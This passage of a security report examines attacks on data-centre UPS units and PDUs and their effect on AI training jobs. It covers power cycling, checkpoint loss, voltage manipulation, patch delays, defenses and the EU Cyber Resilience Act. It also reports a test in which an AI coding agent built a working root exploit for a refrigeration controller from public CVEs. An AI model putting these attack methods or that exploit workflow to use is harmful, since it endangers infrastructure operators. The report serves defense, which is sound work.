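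In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest. Meta found that one slow machine, which was hard to identify, could hold back thousands of GPUs. An intruder who turned off one of a server's power feeds might cause a slowdown that staff took longer to trace than an outage. This is an inference from accidental faults. An alarm from the PDU or the server's power supply could also reveal the cause quickly.

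#### Work that does not stop

A power cut could stop one AI job and barely affect another, because some jobs depend less on every GPU running at once. In reinforcement learning, many GPUs run the model to generate attempts at tasks, and a smaller group uses the results to train it. Reflection used about 80% of one such job's resources to generate attempts, and those GPUs could fail without stopping the trainer. Only about 16% of the failures in that job affected the trainer. When a large fault took down several NVL72 racks, the job lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch.

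### Repeated cuts

If an attacker cut the power every six hours, the job in the example would lose an average of 35 minutes out of every 360, or about 9.7% of its running time. A run that needed 30 days would take about 33. The extra time would be expensive, but training jobs are already interrupted about as often.

| Training job | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Time to resume | Time spent on useful training |
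|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (published 2024) | 16,000 | 3.1 hours | Not given | Over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | Not given | Not given | Up to 97% |
| Meta (2026) | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | Not given | 95–97% |
| Reflection's Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 5.1 hours | 9.7 minutes | 77%, rising to 92% near the end |
| Meta, synchronous (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 10 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, with replicas (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes | 80% |

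The first, third and fourth intervals follow from the published counts or rates. The 32,000-GPU figure also assumes eight GPUs per server. The Llama 3 calculation includes only the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, not the 47 planned ones. Four power cuts a day would have increased Meta's unexpected interruptions by about half.

The worked example is probably too pessimistic for a run like Llama 3. If each of the 466 interruptions had lost Meta 35 minutes, the total would have been about 21% of its time, but Meta reported losing less than 10%. The average loss must have been under 17 minutes, if Meta counted repeated work as lost. *Checkmate*'s estimate of $15 million may also be too high, since 15 minutes of repeated work after every failure would have left only about three minutes of Meta's lost time for each restart.

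For synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, the 44% estimate may be too high, because Salpekar and colleagues subtract ten minutes of recovery from each 18-minute interval but not the time spent repeating lost work. At that scale, accidental failures alone would disrupt a synchronous job far more than a power cut every six hours would disrupt the smaller job.

#### When the job makes no progress

More frequent cuts could stop the job from making any progress. In the example, the job needs 50 minutes of uninterrupted power, 20 to restart and 30 more before it saves a new checkpoint. If every cut came before then, the job would return to the same checkpoint each time. Reflection had a milder version of this problem by accident. On 19 occasions, its job crashed again before it had returned to normal speed.

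Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the work lost to power cycling. With a checkpoint every minute, the job would keep some of its work whenever the power stayed on for more than about 21 minutes, and restart time would account for most of the loss. Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps in its reinforcement learning run, so a trainer failure erased at most two steps of work.

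*PHOENIX* (2026) proposes reducing the restart time too, by replacing failed machines while the rest of the job stays in place. It also warns that failures on large systems can come in bursts and vary from system to system, so the average interval between failures may be misleading even without an attacker. Replacing machines would still require working spares, and no checkpointing method helps if the power never stays on long enough to load a checkpoint.

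An attacker probably could not continue for long without being noticed. Reflection always had two people on call during its runs, and they recorded every failure and restart in a shared log. Several cuts to the same rack would point to its power equipment. Staff could then disconnect the PDU or UPS card from the network and, if the equipment allowed it, control the power by hand. The cuts might still continue if the attacker had already scheduled them on the device, as attackers did with the UPS units in Ukraine.

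#### Why ordinary failure rates may mislead

The published failure rates mostly describe faults in individual components. In Meta's Llama 3 run, three of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from power supplies, compared with 148 from faulty GPUs. A power cut to a whole rack or UPS would affect many components at once, and systems that recover well from single failures might not recover as well from that.

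Reflection's experience is more relevant. Power faults caused most of its sudden server crashes, and several power events made its entire fleet unusable. Reflection still completed the run, so even a total loss of power doesn't have to end a training project. But it doesn't say how long those outages lasted, and the 9.7-minute median for all recoveries probably comes from much smaller faults.

### Hardware after abrupt power loss

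Chips do not normally break when they lose power. More likely problems are interrupted writes to storage, a surge of current when power returns, and components already close to failure that do not restart.

#### Restarting many machines at once

The capacitors in a server's power supply discharge during a power cut. When power returns, they recharge and briefly draw a high current, known as inrush current. Power supplies include circuits to limit it, and data centers often restart equipment in stages so that the surges do not coincide.

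An intruder who controlled a PDU might be able to remove the delays between its outlets, so that the connected equipment powers on all at once. The resulting surge could trip a breaker, and someone might have to reset it in person, which would prolong the outage. This is inferred from how the equipment works, and the size of the surge in an accelerator rack would depend on its power supplies.

#### Heating and cooling

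Chips, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling strains, and can eventually crack, the connections between them. Power cycling would add to this wear.

The extra wear from a few cuts is probably small, because training already makes GPUs switch between heavy and light work. Meta reported that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power use at the same moment, for example while waiting for a checkpoint, changing the data center's power use by on the order of tens of megawatts. Turning a server off is not equivalent to such a pause, because the server cools further. Months of frequent cuts might matter, but an operator would almost certainly stop them sooner.

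#### Storage

Sudden power loss is a greater threat to data than to processors. Ordinary solid-state drives sometimes lose or corrupt recent writes, and a few stop working altogether. Many data center drives contain capacitors that hold enough energy to finish a write.

A corrupted checkpoint could set a job back further than the power cut alone, because the job would have to restart from an older checkpoint. Keeping several checkpoints, at least one of them on a system with separate power, limits the loss.

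On February 14, a power event rebooted every GPU server at once in a data center run by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs (Lambda, 2026). The servers returned quickly, but their storage had disconnected and customers' jobs failed. By a later update, Lambda had restored only part of its UPS redundancy and was still working on the storage.

#### Machines that do not come back

Several other sites have reported GPU servers that stayed off after a power problem.

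| Site | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | A breaker tripped | Power returned in about two hours, but servers stayed off until the next day |
| Georgia Tech | An outage | Staff could not turn on 54 servers remotely, including 19 with V100 GPUs |
| A DGX A100 owner | A site power outage | One of four servers would not start, and another had a different problem |
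| Sigma2, Norway, 2025 | An electrical fault in a GPU rack | The rack was out of use for almost ten weeks |

The delay at Davis occurred because staff could not get back to the power equipment until the following day (HPC at UCD, *Hive*, 2026). The servers at Georgia Tech may have needed only an on-site visit, since the notice does not specify what was wrong with them (IsDown, *Need to monitor Georgia Tech IT outages?*).

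*DGX A100 does not power up after power outage* is a report from one user, Wayne, whose server ran its fans at full speed but did not respond to its power button. The outage could have damaged the server, or the first restart in months could have exposed an existing fault.

Sigma2's *Electrical problems in Betzy GPU rack* (2025) records the longest outage but is the least useful guide to what an attack through a PDU would do. The rack had an electrical fault, and technicians had to travel to the site, inspect every component and wait for parts. Opening a PDU's relay on command does not cause such a fault. The case does show how long repairs could take if an attack damaged a rack.

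In older supercomputer clusters, hardware failures became several times more common in the month after a power problem. Power supplies, circuit boards and memory failed more often, but processors showed no clear increase. The power problems included surges and equipment faults, which may have done more harm than the loss of power. The clusters also predate modern accelerators, so the increase is a reason to keep spare parts but not a reliable estimate for GPU racks.

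#### How well operators can recover

Operators can recover from a single power cut within minutes if they have a surviving checkpoint and enough spare machines. Reflection's system handled 89 of 99 failures in its large reinforcement learning job without human help. In two others, automatic recovery failed and staff had to restore service.

Recovery can take hours or weeks if the operator has to wait for the damaged or disconnected rack. Testing may add more time after a repair. Reflection, for example, tests each repaired server for 2 to 2.5 hours before using it again.

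Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reports that power problems are still the leading cause of outages with a significant impact, mainly because of faults in UPS systems, transfer switches and generators. Plans for handling these failures would also help after an attack, but staff would have to make sure that the intruder could not repeat it.

### Altered voltage or frequency

A UPS normally protects servers from irregular grid voltage. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a review of how data centers connect to the grid, explains that server power supplies can shut down during short, deep voltage dips unless a UPS or similar control supports them. If altered firmware made the UPS itself supply irregular voltage, the servers would depend on breakers, other protective equipment and their own power supplies.

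#### What server power supplies accept

Server power supplies rated for 200 to 240 volts, like those in the DGX B300, typically tolerate 180 to 264 volts, about 10% beyond the rated range, and frequencies from 47 to 63 hertz. The exact limits depend on the model.

The ITIC curve, an industry guideline for computers and similar equipment, allows 90% to 110% of normal voltage indefinitely and larger deviations briefly. Equipment should keep running through a complete interruption of 20 milliseconds, or through half a second at 70% or 120% of normal voltage.

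When the input voltage falls too low, a power supply turns off to protect itself. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that IT equipment typically drops out at 50% to 70% of normal voltage (120 to 168 volts on a 240-volt supply), depending on how long the dip lasts. A dropout would affect a training job in the same way as a power cut.

A smaller voltage reduction would increase the current that servers draw, because their power supplies draw roughly constant power. A DGX B300 using 14.5 kW would draw about 60 amps in total at 240 volts and 73 amps at 200 volts. The higher current is within the normal operating range, but it could trip a breaker if the owner had sized the circuit only for 240 volts.

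#### What a compromised UPS could produce

The table shows how a server would probably respond to different changes in the UPS output.

| Change in the UPS output | Likely effect on a server | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A standard setting from 200 to 240 volts | Keeps running | NVIDIA's rating for the DGX B300 |
| A dip below 50–70% of normal | Turns off | Measurements on IT equipment |
| A frequency from 47 to 63 hertz | Keeps running | Typical power supply limits |
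| A voltage well above 110% of normal | May turn off or suffer damage | Inference |
| A distorted waveform | Uncertain | Inference |

An intruder limited to APC's standard voltage settings could turn the power off but would struggle to damage a power supply designed for the same voltage range. Seriously distorting the output would require forged firmware, as in the Armis tests.

Too much voltage is more dangerous to a power supply than too little. A power supply can stop converting electricity when it detects a fault, but parts of its input circuit may remain connected to the incoming voltage. Surge protectors absorb brief spikes but can overheat if the excess voltage continues. Damage is therefore plausible, and its extent would depend on how high the voltage went and how quickly other equipment cut the power.

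An altered waveform would probably damage the power supplies before the GPUs. In an NVL72 rack, the power shelves and the converters in the servers each regulate their own output voltage, so the waveform would have to get past all of them to reach a GPU. A failing power supply might still harm equipment connected to it.

Frequency should matter less to the servers, because their power supplies convert AC to DC. Transformers and some motors are more sensitive to it, so unusual frequencies might affect distribution or cooling equipment first. The effect would vary with the site's design.

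#### What nobody has shown for large systems

Armis, Claroty, Trellix and ivision describe no test in which distorted power reached an accelerator server. Manufacturers routinely test their power supplies against abnormal input during development, and their results would be a better guide to the effect on a server than the damage to a small UPS.

The Armis result is also poor evidence about the UPS units in an AI hall. A 1,200 kVA unit has about 800 times the capacity of the one Armis altered, uses a different circuit, and probably has different software and protection. The capacitor in the Smart-UPS burst because of how that model connected its battery and transformer, so a larger unit may not have the same weakness.

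Altered firmware in a large double-conversion UPS could in principle do more harm, but no one has publicly demonstrated forged firmware that controls the inverter in the Vertiv or Galaxy units. To settle the question, researchers would need to test a large UPS under load, with its normal protection in place and accelerator power supplies connected.

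## Why flawed units stay unpatched and what limits the risk

Where manufacturers have released new firmware, it fixes most of the disclosed flaws. Many owners are slow to install it because the units that need the update also keep their servers running.

### Why owners put off updates

Barak Hadad of Armis said in Help Net Security's *Widely used UPS devices can be hijacked and destroyed remotely* that Schneider Electric could not risk installing the TLStorm fixes without its customers' agreement, because some Smart-UPS models need downtime for a firmware upgrade. The company was technically able to install fixes remotely on SmartConnect units, which accept upgrade orders from the cloud. But in a forum reply that month, Schneider Electric (2022) told owners that new firmware would appear in the SmartConnect portal and that they would have to install it by following prompts there or on the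 unit's display.

Caution about upgrading UPS firmware is reasonable. Schneider Electric's *How to Upgrade Firmware on Smart-UPS Models Using the Firmware Upgrade Wizard* warns that the battery cannot supply the load during an upgrade, which may take 25 to 30 minutes. If the mains fails then, the connected equipment loses power without a clean shutdown. The risk from a single upgrade is small. At a site with one mains failure a year, the chance that it begins in a given half hour is about 1 in 17,500 (0.5 hours ÷ 8,760 hours).

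A bigger obstacle is that some models must turn off their output before they can be updated. Schneider Electric says that most can keep it on, but for the rest, staff must shut down everything the UPS supplies. If that includes the network equipment carrying the update, staff cannot use the management card and must connect a computer to the UPS. The company's upgrade program can update certain models only over the serial cable that came with the unit, which the owner may have lost.

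Redundant power feeds make patching easier. Staff at a large data center can often update the UPS on one feed while the other powers the servers, though a fault on the second feed during the update would cause an outage. A small office with only one UPS can't do this.

Updates can also cause problems. In an undated notice, Schneider Electric told owners of many Smart-UPS SRT and XU models not to update their firmware until it had resolved an issue. Its current instructions recommend upgrading the SRT, XP and XU series only on the advice of technical support or an official communication. A security notice would presumably count, but owners would have to read it to know they should upgrade.

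CISA points out that responsibility for a UPS can lie outside the IT department. The security team may therefore learn of a flaw but have no authority to schedule the patch, and the facilities staff who could schedule it may never see the vulnerability notice. Armis' researchers told Help Net Security that UPS units are "often installed and forgotten".

### How many units are out of date

In June 2023, Armis reported that 60% of UPS units had at least one unpatched critical flaw, based on data from its monitoring platform. In Claroty's 2026 sample, 23% ran outdated firmware. Armis counted flaws in manufacturing, utilities and transportation, while Claroty counted old firmware in large data centers, so the lower figure does not show that owners have improved.

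Both figures depend on more than how careful owners are. By 2023, Schneider Electric had declined to fix some discontinued Smart-UPS models, so their owners had nothing to install. Some older Smart-UPS models also accept forged updates even when they run the newest firmware available. There appears to be no published figure for the share of Smart-UPS, iBoot or Vertiv units that have received the fixes for the flaws described here.

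### An AI agent reproduces known flaws

While an owner waits for a convenient time to update, attackers can study the flaw. In October 2026, after attackers targeted Danfoss refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, Team82 tested how much an AI agent could speed up this work. In *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, Zaltzman (2026) describes asking the agent to reproduce three flaws the team had already disclosed in a Danfoss refrigeration controller. They included a login bypass and a command injection, which lets an attacker run operating system commands.

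The agent used Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. It started with the public CVE numbers, the type of each flaw, some analysis tools and the controller's firmware, which was unencrypted and which anyone could download from Danfoss' website without registering. In about 28 minutes and for about $6 in AI usage, the agent produced a working exploit that gave full control of a controller in the laboratory.

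The agent needed the researchers' help. It reproduced two of the flaws but misunderstood the login bypass and confidently pursued the wrong approach. The researchers redirected it and connected it to Ghidra, a program for analyzing compiled code, so that it could examine the controller's 67-megabyte main application. It then reproduced the bypass and combined it with the command injection. An attacker who could not tell that the agent's first approach was wrong might have gotten no further. The $6 figure also excludes the researchers' time and the cost of the controller.

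#### What the test implies for power equipment

Of the power devices, Vertiv's cards most closely match the Danfoss test. Even before Claroty published the details, an attacker with an AI agent would have had downloadable firmware and a brief public advisory, much the same starting material as in that test. The same may be true of Eaton's unpatched PDUs if attackers can get the firmware.

APC's encrypted firmware would have been harder to attack this way. An agent could help analyze the code, but someone would first have to extract it from a unit, as Armis did.

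The CVE entries identified what the agent should look for, so the test was not designed to show whether it could discover new flaws. Zaltzman writes that the team gave the agent no original research, but Team82 had published some details earlier in the year, and Zaltzman does not say whether the agent could search the web. One successful run also gives little idea of how often the method would work. Zaltzman calls the model relatively modest, though, and a stronger one might need less help.

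An attacker with a faster exploit still needs access to the device. Team82's quick searches found thousands of potentially exposed Danfoss devices on the internet, but few of the UPS units and PDUs in Claroty's data center sample were directly exposed.

### What each defense would have stopped

Until owners can install an update, they have to rely on other defenses. The table gives estimates of whether each of five measures, used alone, would have stopped the attacks and demonstrated methods described earlier. Only signed firmware has to come from the manufacturer.

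| Attack or method | New password | Login page off the internet | Separate management network | Cloud control off | Signed firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins with default passwords, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Forged Smart-UPS firmware through SmartConnect | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| iBoot takeover through the cloud service | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Vertiv login bypass | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | No |
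| UPS shutdowns in Ukraine, 2015 | No | No | Maybe | No | No |
| PowerPanel intrusion, 2026 | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No | No |

#### Passwords and internet access

A new password doesn't protect against a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login, or against an attacker who has stolen that password. In Ukraine, a second login factor on the VPN would probably have helped more than a stronger password on the UPS.

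Taking the login page off the internet also protects against flaws that nobody has disclosed yet. It would have kept outsiders from using the Vertiv bypass directly, but it would not have stopped an intruder already on the company's network. It does not affect cloud connections.

#### A separate management network

As the fundamental protection for data centers, Claroty recommends dividing the network and strictly limiting what can cross between the parts. Claroty sells products for this purpose, but the advice is sound because separating the network requires no UPS downtime and also protects equipment that accepts Modbus commands without a login.

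How well it works depends on the connections that remain:

- If the network allows outgoing traffic to any address, an attacker can still use the SmartConnect and iBoot cloud methods.
- If administrators reach it through a VPN that asks only for a password, an intruder can steal the password, as in Ukraine.
- If a domain controller runs the UPS software, it can connect the two networks.

The equipment that enforces the separation can have flaws too, as Armis found in Aruba and Avaya switches.

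#### Cloud control and signed firmware

Turning off cloud control would have stopped both attacks that go through a manufacturer's service, but the owner then loses remote access and, with SmartConnect, the prompts about new firmware. Someone then has to check for updates, so a forgotten unit is more likely to stay unpatched.

Firmware signature checks would have blocked forged Smart-UPS updates. On the iBoot PDU, they would have helped only if the unit also checked signatures on the web pages it downloaded. Signature checks do not restrict ordinary commands, so they would not have prevented the shutdowns in Ukraine.

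A signature identifies who released the firmware but doesn't guarantee that the firmware is safe. If a device accepts older signed versions, an attacker might reinstall one with a known flaw. Schneider Electric advises against returning to earlier firmware, which suggests that some Smart-UPS units allow it.

#### Hardware limits

Some protections still work after an attacker has replaced the firmware, because they don't depend on software. In the Armis test, a hardware circuit kept the battery from short-circuiting but did not protect the capacitor that burst.

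A temperature switch wired to disconnect the battery might have saved the capacitor, but the designers would have had to anticipate that kind of misuse. Such protection also works by cutting the power, so the attacker may still cause an outage, though that is usually easier to recover from than damaged equipment.

#### Local approval

A device could prevent remote shutdowns by requiring someone on site to press a button before an outlet turns off. None of the products in these cases appears to offer this. This requirement would have stopped an intruder from switching off outlets through an iBoot. A similar control on a UPS could have prevented the shutdowns in Ukraine, if it covered scheduled commands as well as immediate ones.

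The button would have to be part of the circuit that switches the power. If it only sent a signal to the processor, an attacker's program running there could ignore it. Approval in software is weak, as the prompts for SmartConnect updates show. Armis writes that its attack needed no user interaction, so a fake cloud server could apparently skip the prompts.

Local approval would also defeat the purpose of many switched PDUs, which is to restart equipment remotely. In an emergency such as a coolant leak, waiting for someone to reach a button before shutting equipment down could be dangerous. An owner who never needs remote switching can get the same protection by buying a monitored PDU instead.

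### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Owners cannot add signed firmware or secure default settings to a product that lacks them. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the connected hardware and software they sell in the EU. The act doesn't name UPS units or PDUs, but its broad definition should cover networked models, their management cards and programs such as PowerPanel.

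Several of its requirements correspond to problems in the cases:

| Problem | Requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| Default passwords and unnecessary open services | A secure default configuration |
| Unsigned Smart-UPS firmware | Protection of programs against unauthorized changes, and secure distribution of updates |
| Dataprobe's missing ownership check | Access controls, including in cloud functions that the product needs |
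| Months without a fix for Galaxy units | Security updates without delay, normally free of charge |
| Eaton's end of support for PADM | Support for at least five years in most cases, with the end date shown at purchase |
| Unexplained shutdowns | Records of access to the product and changes to it |

The Act's requirements are general. For example, it does not specifically require firmware signing, though a manufacturer would struggle to defend using a checksum like APC's. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

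#### Reporting since September 2026

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents at the manufacturer, such as someone inserting malicious code into its updates.

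Flaws that researchers find in good faith do not trigger the duty to report. Schneider Electric would not have had to report TLStorm under these rules because there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The duty also covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. If Eaton learned that attackers were exploiting the flaws in PADM devices sold in the EU, it would have to report this, but the Act would not require a patch.

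#### The main duties from December 2027

The remaining duties for manufacturers apply from December 11, 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Because UPS units often stay in service for many years, much of the equipment in today's data centers will probably never have to meet the new requirements.

The Act will also not remove the obstacle Hadad described. Its rules on automatic updates do not apply to products for professional networks where users would not expect such updates, especially where an update could interrupt operations. A data center UPS fits that description, so owners will still have to schedule updates themselves.

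As of December 2026, the timetable appears unchanged. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty has begun, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated the 2027 date in July. Manufacturers still lack most of the technical standards meant to help them show compliance. The first came out on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It covers general principles, and more detailed standards for particular kinds of product are still to come.
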